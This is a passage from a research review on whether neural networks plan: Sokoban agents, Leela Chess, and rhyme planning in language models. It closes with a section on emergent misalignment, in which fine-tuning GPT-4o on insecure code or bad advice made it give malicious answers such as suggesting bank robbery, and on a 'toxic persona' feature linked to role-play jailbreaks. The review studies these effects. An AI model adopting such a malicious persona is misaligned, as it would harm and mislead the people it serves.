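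Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The information about future moves must come from the agent's own computation. A probe could in principle predict even a purely reactive agent's moves by working them out from the board, but a linear probe that reads a single square is far too simple to do this, and probes given the same square of the board itself did much worse.

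When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it planned to push a box to. The plans also became more accurate as the agent waited 15 extra ticks, which helps explain why waiting improves play.

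To test whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They then added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. In the last layer, these edits made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along it in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

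Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues examined copies of the agent saved during its first 50 million training steps and found that extra thinking time reliably helped the agent only once the probes could decode its plans well.

These experiments strongly support the first and third conditions, though hand-built levels are a fairly easy test. On difficult ordinary levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but editing the planned direction of a push had the intended effect only 49% of the time, partly because the agent often did not push a box into a dead end even when the plan was edited to do so. When they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

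The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. A plan might change because the agent has found a flaw in it or because the computation hasn't finished. Telling these apart required finding out how the network builds its plans.

### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many of the DRC's 96 channels represent the plan directly, so probes aren't needed to read it. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They count 59 of these "path channels", which represent the movements of boxes, the agent, or both.

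Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

To test whether these path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. The share of medium levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Editing those for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probes. The probes had partly relied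 on channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it.

The network builds its routes with convolutional kernels, filters like those in the mouse's network. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible routes next to them. Others extend a route by one square at a time. One of these spreads activity in a "right" channel to the next square on the right, where a push to the right would move a box. Its mirror image extends routes backward from the targets. The kernels for turning corners have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

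These kernels contain part of a model of how the environment changes, which model-free training does not provide. The network learned from rewards alone where a push moves a box, and that pushing a box into a wall does not move it.

### One plan, square by square

Here is a simplified version of a level that Taufeeque and colleagues used. Columns are A to C from left to right, and rows are 1 to 3 from top to bottom. A box stands on A1, its target is C3, and the floor is open all around. There are two equally short routes:

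| Stage | Down first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Mark squares at the box and the target | A1 down, B3 right | A1 right, C2 down |
| Extend each piece by one square | A2 down, A3 right | B1 right, C1 down |
| The pieces meet | A1 down, A2 down, A3 right, B3 right | A1 right, B1 right, C1 down, C2 down |
| The directions compete at A1 | "Down" survives | "Right" fades |

The network marks B3 by working backward from the target, C3, because a box on B3 needs one push to the right to reach it. It then marks A3 in the same way. Meanwhile, the forward route from the box has reached A2, where a push down leads to A3, so the two parts of the route meet there.

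The last stage is necessary because the box can't go both ways. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small difference between them quickly grows until only one direction is left. In the real level, the weights slightly favor "down", which breaks the tie. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

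The network handles dead ends differently, by weakening the route that led to them. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It went straight, as expected from the stronger kernels, then turned a corner and ran into a wall. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the same kernels that extend a route also spread these numbers back along it. This weakened the bad route as far as the junction. The other branch then replaced it and connected with the route from the box.

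Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the numbers at the wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the weakening 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

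This is the missing evidence that the network evaluates routes. It abandons a route because a predicted consequence, running into a wall, feeds back to the choice that led there. This also explains why waiting helps, since routes need time to grow and meet before one displaces another.

The researchers also used the explanation to fix a failure. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, the agent often got stuck because activity in the path channels faded as routes got longer. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed.

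Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. The account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving a seemingly irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. The policy network, the part that proposes moves, can also play without the search. It chooses each move in a single pass through a 15-layer transformer, yet it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

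According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the network it studies learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier model had carried out, so its training did involve a planner. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that learned in the same way. Training therefore pushed the network in the 2024 study to predict what a search would find, but nothing in its architecture performs a search. It could have learned to look ahead, or it could have learned a huge number of patterns that tend to accompany good moves.

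Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

Leela stores a separate vector for each square, so the researchers could test this by activation patching. They changed one detail of each position, choosing changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into a run on the original. They measured the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

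In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight linking those two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all the other weights to zero.

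Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information away from h4, which should have prevented Leela from using what a rook on h4 would attack. Among puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the relevant piece in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

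A probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The piece-movement result is probably the most informative of these because it is harder to explain by memorization. A memorized pattern for a knight sacrifice might involve h4, but it is less clear why it would depend on what a rook could do from that square before any rook is there. However, the destination of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when it differed from that of the first move, which is strange if the network works through a line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, but they aren't sure.

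Jenner et al. (2024) tested only one line of play per puzzle and didn't claim that Leela compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether it does, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the activations at the destination square of the third move in one line often made Leela favor the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network chooses between the lines based on what happens later in each.

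Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than for a random network. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when checkmate was near. In other kinds of puzzle, it mattered less or other heads mattered instead. Cruz concedes that the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

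The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds. Like Othello-GPT, Leela has too few layers to run a long loop, so its look-ahead must consist of a limited number of specialized steps. Leela clearly uses information about specific future moves, but nobody has shown that it has a general procedure, like the DRC's, for exploring them.

### When the right move loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often doesn't play the move its look-ahead supports. They found Leela's top-ranked move after each layer using a version of the logit lens, a method that turns activations from the middle of the network directly into an output, skipping the remaining layers.

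Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was wrong. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles, but something later in the network outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to test whether an earlier layer had found the right move only by luck. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and cutting the single attention weight again had a large effect. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

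The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68% of them. Its last layers also shift towards safer play in ordinary positions. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations in layer 13 to make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That number makes the evidence for an override look a little stronger than it is. In a general set of puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Attacking moves usually work in puzzles, so making any player more aggressive should help, whether or not it had already found the answer. The steering does show that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. The network still solved 63% of the forgotten puzzles just before its last block of neurons, which is better evidence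 for an override.

To test whether Leela's training rewarded the quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues took each forgotten puzzle and ran the tree search that produces the training data. On average, the search put 93% of its weight on the correct move, so training would have rewarded that move if such positions had come up. They were probably too rare, and a habit of safe play that is sensible in most games carried over to them. The last layers are still useful overall, since a version of Leela that stops one layer early plays much worse.

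This limits what anyone can predict from a mechanism. Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would expect it to find a checkmate two moves away, but in these positions it doesn't.

### Search, but with what objective?

The DRC learned to plan through model-free training, contrary to the expectation that such training produces only reactive habits. Guez and colleagues hypothesized this five years before anyone found a plan inside the network, and they could easily have been wrong. They also correctly inferred from the waiting experiments that the agent refines its strategy through a series of identical steps. They didn't predict path channels or routes that grow from both ends.

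Their claim that the network had no special structure for planning needs qualification, though. The DRC's memory has a cell for every square of the board, and its kernels act on neighboring squares, so the architecture is almost ideal for representing a route. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without memory, but nobody has described its mechanism in similar detail.

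The results fit the argument that varied tasks favor search, but they don't test it, because these studies examined only agents trained on one large set of levels. Guez and colleagues also trained agents on only 1,000 and 10,000 levels. If the argument is right, path channels should be weaker or missing in agents trained with little variety.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires an internal objective, and the evidence for one is much weaker. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search in their strict sense. But in 2025, after working out the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the path channels act as a value function, because targets add positive numbers, obstacles add negative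 ones, and the network selects the route with the strongest activity.

They also showed that this measure of value differs from the reward. The reward favors short routes because the agent loses points with every step. The agent usually takes short routes, but only because they tend to connect first. The researchers set the agent's memory by hand so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route each needed two more squares to reach the target, and the agent chose the longer one. It chose the shorter route when that route needed two more squares and the longer one needed three.

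This is a harmless example of a learned preference that matches the intended one only in training. The preference isn't represented as a separate objective, because the same numbers record the route and determine whether it wins, and the preference for quick connections comes from how the kernels work. To find a separate objective, researchers would need an edit that made the agent plan equally well for a different result, such as pushing every box into a corner. Moving the activations that mark a target would probably change only the agent's belief about where the target is, as with the mouse's cheese.

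Leela does have a separate output that estimates who will win, which its designers built in for the tree search. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela ranks first. The policy network doesn't use this estimate to choose moves when it plays alone.

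## Rhyming verse: whether next-word predictors plan ahead

A Sokoban agent that ignores later moves will fail many levels, so its training clearly rewards planning. Language models get most of their training by predicting existing text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there depends only on the probability it gave to the actual next token. Its predictions don't change the text, so favoring a word that would make the rest of the line hard to finish doesn't increase its loss on later tokens.

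This supports the prediction that a model writing a rhyming couplet, a pair of lines whose last words rhyme, should write the second line word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end. Researchers at Anthropic call this improvisation. A model that plans would instead represent a possible last word before starting the line, and that representation would influence the words leading up to it.

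### The loss on later words trains earlier positions

The argument for improvisation overlooks attention. When a transformer predicts the tenth word of a line, it reads activations from the first nine positions. Gradient descent therefore also adjusts the computation at those positions to lower the loss on the tenth word. To see this, suppose each position i had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient for θᵢ is then

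∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

where the sum runs over all later positions. The term on the left trains position i to predict its own next token, and the sum trains it to help with later ones. Real transformers use the same weights everywhere, so training adds up these gradients over all positions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways a model could come to hold information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token because it will help at a later position. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models by leaving out the gradient terms through which losses at later positions shape computation at earlier ones. If a myopic model does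 worse than an ordinary one, the difference comes from pre-caching.

They first built a task that requires computing values before they are needed. At each position, the model receives a random number x. It usually has to repeat the number, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to calculate one at each position and store it. Ordinary two-layer transformers did this. With p = 0.3, their loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic transformers and 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p = 0.01, when each stored value has a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model did far better than the myopic one.

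On natural text, pre-caching mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. In another family of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more as the models got larger.

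*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under ordinary training and 3.29 under myopic training. The paper also describes another way for a model to learn features that don't help with the next token. Because all positions share the same weights, a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it isn't. This helps explain why Othello-GPT represents squares that have no effect on the next legal move, though less accurately than squares that do.

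So the loss allows planning, but a language model still may not plan. Rofin and colleagues examined Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and found that the features that mattered most for later predictions were not the ones that best revealed upcoming tokens. They consider this strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs. But they tested only a few tokens ahead in ordinary text, where there is little to plan for.

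Verse also makes pre-caching harder to distinguish from breadcrumbs. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so guessing the rhyme makes the words leading up to it easier to predict. A guess about the last word can therefore lower the loss on the next word, and training could favour such guesses even in a myopic model.

### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, writes rhyming couplets. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected two parallel paths that met at the last word, one making sure that the word made sense and the other that it rhymed. They published this prediction only with the result, but they had little reason to invent one that failed.

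Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the full study in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To trace the model's computation, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and corrected the transcoder's errors. They could then work backward from an output word, calculating how much each feature contributed to it and which earlier features had activated that feature. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing the same features in that model.

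The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" backward, an important part of the path ran through the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" as the last word.

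Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". When the researchers also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model produced wording that led to "habit" instead. Across a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. The model usually built a sentence around the new word, such as one about a path lit for "a lone white rabbit".

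This is strong evidence of planning in these poems. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme, so switching between them shows that the model represented particular words, not just a sound. The changes in the middle of the line are even harder to explain if the model deals with the rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on this model, because its weights aren't public.

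### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which takes much less compute than training a transcoder. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they collected 85 first lines to make the steering vectors and 20 for testing. Each steering vector was the average difference in activations between two families, and they added 1.5 times this vector to the model's activations at a single token.

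Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. Without steering, one model continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also tested whether those words lead towards the rhyme. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line, so nothing indicated that the line should rhyme. Every model still chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance would explain. For lines written under steering, the models chose a word from the new rhyme family about as often as they chose one from the original family for ordinary lines.

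They found similar results for questions with one-word answers. Steering models at the end of a question towards an answer like "heart" instead of "eye" made them write "a" more often and "an" less often. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

That conclusion is too strong for rhymes, because an improvising model would also respond to steering on the first line's last word. If the edit makes "pain" look like "sick", a model that looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line will rhyme with "sick". The gap-filling test is more informative, but a model could pass it by choosing one or two suitable words near the end, such as "golden" before "light". Some of the effect could also come from the topic, since lines that rhyme with "night" are probably more likely to be about light.

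### Circuits that appear with scale

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation causes the model both to produce the word or concept (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They tested this on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using transcoders to trace features as in the Claude study.

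They began by testing whether models plan just one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases that models had got wrong, including in the middle-sized models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

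Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion model rhymed about 60% of the time, but the circuit it used was close to the improvisation that Anthropic had expected in Claude:

1. The model starts the second line with little influence from the rhyme.
2. Towards the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active.
3. These make attention heads look back at the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there.
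4. The copied sound promotes a word that rhymes.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met their condition for forward planning. To test backward planning, they took second lines written under this steering, removed the last word and had the steered model complete them. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as when it completed the original lines, so the steered wording hadn't made the new rhyme more likely.

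This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in every model, including Qwen3 models. But a few well-chosen words near the end could produce a result above chance in their test without making much difference in this one. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular upcoming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". These features might represent plans for a short phrase instead of a whole line.

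### Readable in every family, used in one model

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude does. Linear probes trained on 1,000 couplets could predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, similar probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

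To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that were identical except for the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word. These are the rates when they copied every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
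|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. Copying a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of lines, the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. Around layer 30 of 62, the effective place to edit shifts from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which together accounted for about 90% of the effect.

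Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and that it worked in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, because a 9-billion-parameter model does and a 70-billion-parameter one doesn't.

### The September stress test

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using publicly available transcoders. No suitable tools existed for tracing features backward from a finished rhyme with these transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features that directly promote words with a given rhyme.

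In the closest match to the original experiment, Jacopin suppressed one rhyme, injected a word at the line break, and had the model write a whole line. The model usually wrote the injected word immediately. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word "around", as in "Around the town, she went about." But the rhyme at the end hardly changed. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, and most of this rise disappeared when Jacopin excluded lines that ended in the injected word itself. The 8,640 lines from three of the models, including those written without any edit, showed no convincing sign that the edits redirected the rhyme.

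This failure could have come from searching for the wrong kind of feature, since a feature that promotes a word immediately may be quite different from one that represents a word for later. Jacopin therefore also used activation patching, which doesn't require finding any features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied all the activations at the following line break from one to the other. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

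This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't use the line break to choose its rhyme. The patching test covered only that model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely in this kind of poem. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, a 2025 study, reported a consistent result. When given the carrot line, a chat version of Gemma 2 2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The study found no circuit that met its criteria for planning, and suppressing features for "habit" didn't change the words before it, although a similar intervention had done so in Claude.

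Jacopin doesn't claim to have refuted the Claude finding. Jacopin's models are probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Ma and Rui also found no Gemma-3 model below 27 billion weights that used the line break.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask how an improvising model would respond to each edit:

| Edit | Would an improvising model respond? | Where the edit changed the rhyme |
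|---|---|---|
| Change the rhyme sound on the last word of the first line | Yes, when it looks back for the sound | All 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested |
| Change the rhyme sound at the line break | Yes, if it has copied the sound there | Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, but not Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B |
| Inject a particular word at the line break | Probably not | Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the small models that Jacopin tested |

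Ma and Rui's experiment shows that Gemma-3-27B moves rhyme information to the line break and uses it from there. It doesn't show that the model has chosen a word, or that the rhyme affects the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence that the rhyme does affect the middle, because when they steered the model at the line break, the lines it wrote also tended to lead back to the new rhyme.

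The negative results are limited in a similar way. A model could plan at the last word of the first line, or a few words into the second, without using the line break. Ma and Rui's results for Llama-3.1-70B therefore show where the model stores the rhyme, but not whether it plans.

Differences in training could matter too. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further to be an assistant, so it isn't purely a next-word predictor. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning, because the model then has to continue from its own bad choices. Maar and colleagues also found that chat versions generally scored higher on their measures of planning. However, steering at the line break also worked in versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B that had no chat training, so this use of the line break doesn't depend on chat training.

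The most useful comparison would apply all of these methods to one model, most obviously Gemma-3-27B, using the same poems. Researchers could train a transcoder for it, trace the rhymes as in the Claude study, and then replace one planned word with another that has the same sound, such as "rabbit" with "habit". This should change both the ending and the words leading up to it if the model had planned a word, but would change nothing if it had stored only the sound. Patching the whole line break from another poem can't substitute for this test, because it could also carry over that poem's topic.

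Repeating the experiment in Llama-3.1-70B at the last word of the first line would show whether that model plans in a different place or doesn't plan. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the plan comes from next-word prediction.

The strong prediction that language models don't plan ahead is false for at least some models. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead on some poems, and the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen studied plans over a much shorter distance, representing "accountant" before it chooses "an". But the evidence doesn't establish that language models in general plan their rhymes. In most of the Qwen3 couplets, the model seems to look back for the rhyme only near the end of the line.

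## Fine-tuned language models: predictions about character and reward-seeking

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then often apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores its answers. The simplest prediction about fine-tuning is that the model will learn what the examples show and little else. For example, a model trained to write bad code would write bad code and otherwise stay the same.

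### From bad code to malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a set the researchers selected. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary jailbreak because a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests.

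Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. So the effect depends on what the insecure answers imply about the assistant that wrote them, not just on the code.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are unusually good evidence that people expected different results, though they don't test any particular theory of fine-tuning.

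Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on this data and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

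Models became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the datasets of wrong answers, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning weakens the model's training to refuse.

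Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. The wrong answers used to fine-tune GPT-4o came from a model that had been told to be wrong, so GPT-4o might have copied other traces of malice in them. The o3-mini result helps to rule out this explanation, because a grader's score contains far less information than a written answer. A score is unlikely to teach a model a whole character from scratch, but it could strengthen one the model already has.

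### How training could strengthen a character

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people, including villains. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

A simplified calculation shows why a small dataset might be enough. Suppose the model is a mixture of a helpful character and a malicious one, and training updates their odds by Bayes' rule. After n bad examples, the odds of the malicious character are

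odds before × (p_malicious / p_helpful)ⁿ

where each p is the probability that the character would write such an answer. Say the odds start at 1 to 999, and the malicious character writes insecure code half the time while the helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each example multiplies the odds by 50, so after two examples the malicious character is already ahead, by 2.5 to 1. Real training isn't this tidy, and it takes many more examples. But the calculation also explains the result with the security class. A helpful character would write insecure code for a student who asked for it, so those examples don't favor the malicious character.

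This explanation is incomplete because a narrow habit, such as "put security flaws in Python code", would fit the training examples just as well, so something must make the broad change easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Other researchers have tried adding a penalty to the loss to discourage broad changes, which would be unnecessary if fine-tuning already favored narrow habits.

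### Persona features in GPT-4o

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from its middle layer. They then narrowed these down:

1. They ran the model on the 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features based on how much their average activation had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.
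3. They subtracted the same features in the misaligned models and measured whether their behavior improved.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

Wang and colleagues call the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

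The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct ones, the feature was already clearly more active at 5% wrong answers, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The steering results are strong evidence that these features can cause and suppress misaligned behavior. But the team chose the ten features because they had this effect, so their success in the original model isn't separate confirmation. Subtracting them in fine-tuned models is a better test. The toxic persona feature can't be the whole mechanism, because steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviors in any fine-tuned model.

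It is harder to establish with this method whether the character dates from pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. Such an autoencoder will tend to represent any change using concepts from that text, so if fine-tuning had created something new, it might have appeared as a combination of old features.

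Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and these chains of thought also fit the explanation. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while models rewarded for wrong answers more often mentioned other personas, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

### A shared direction in smaller models

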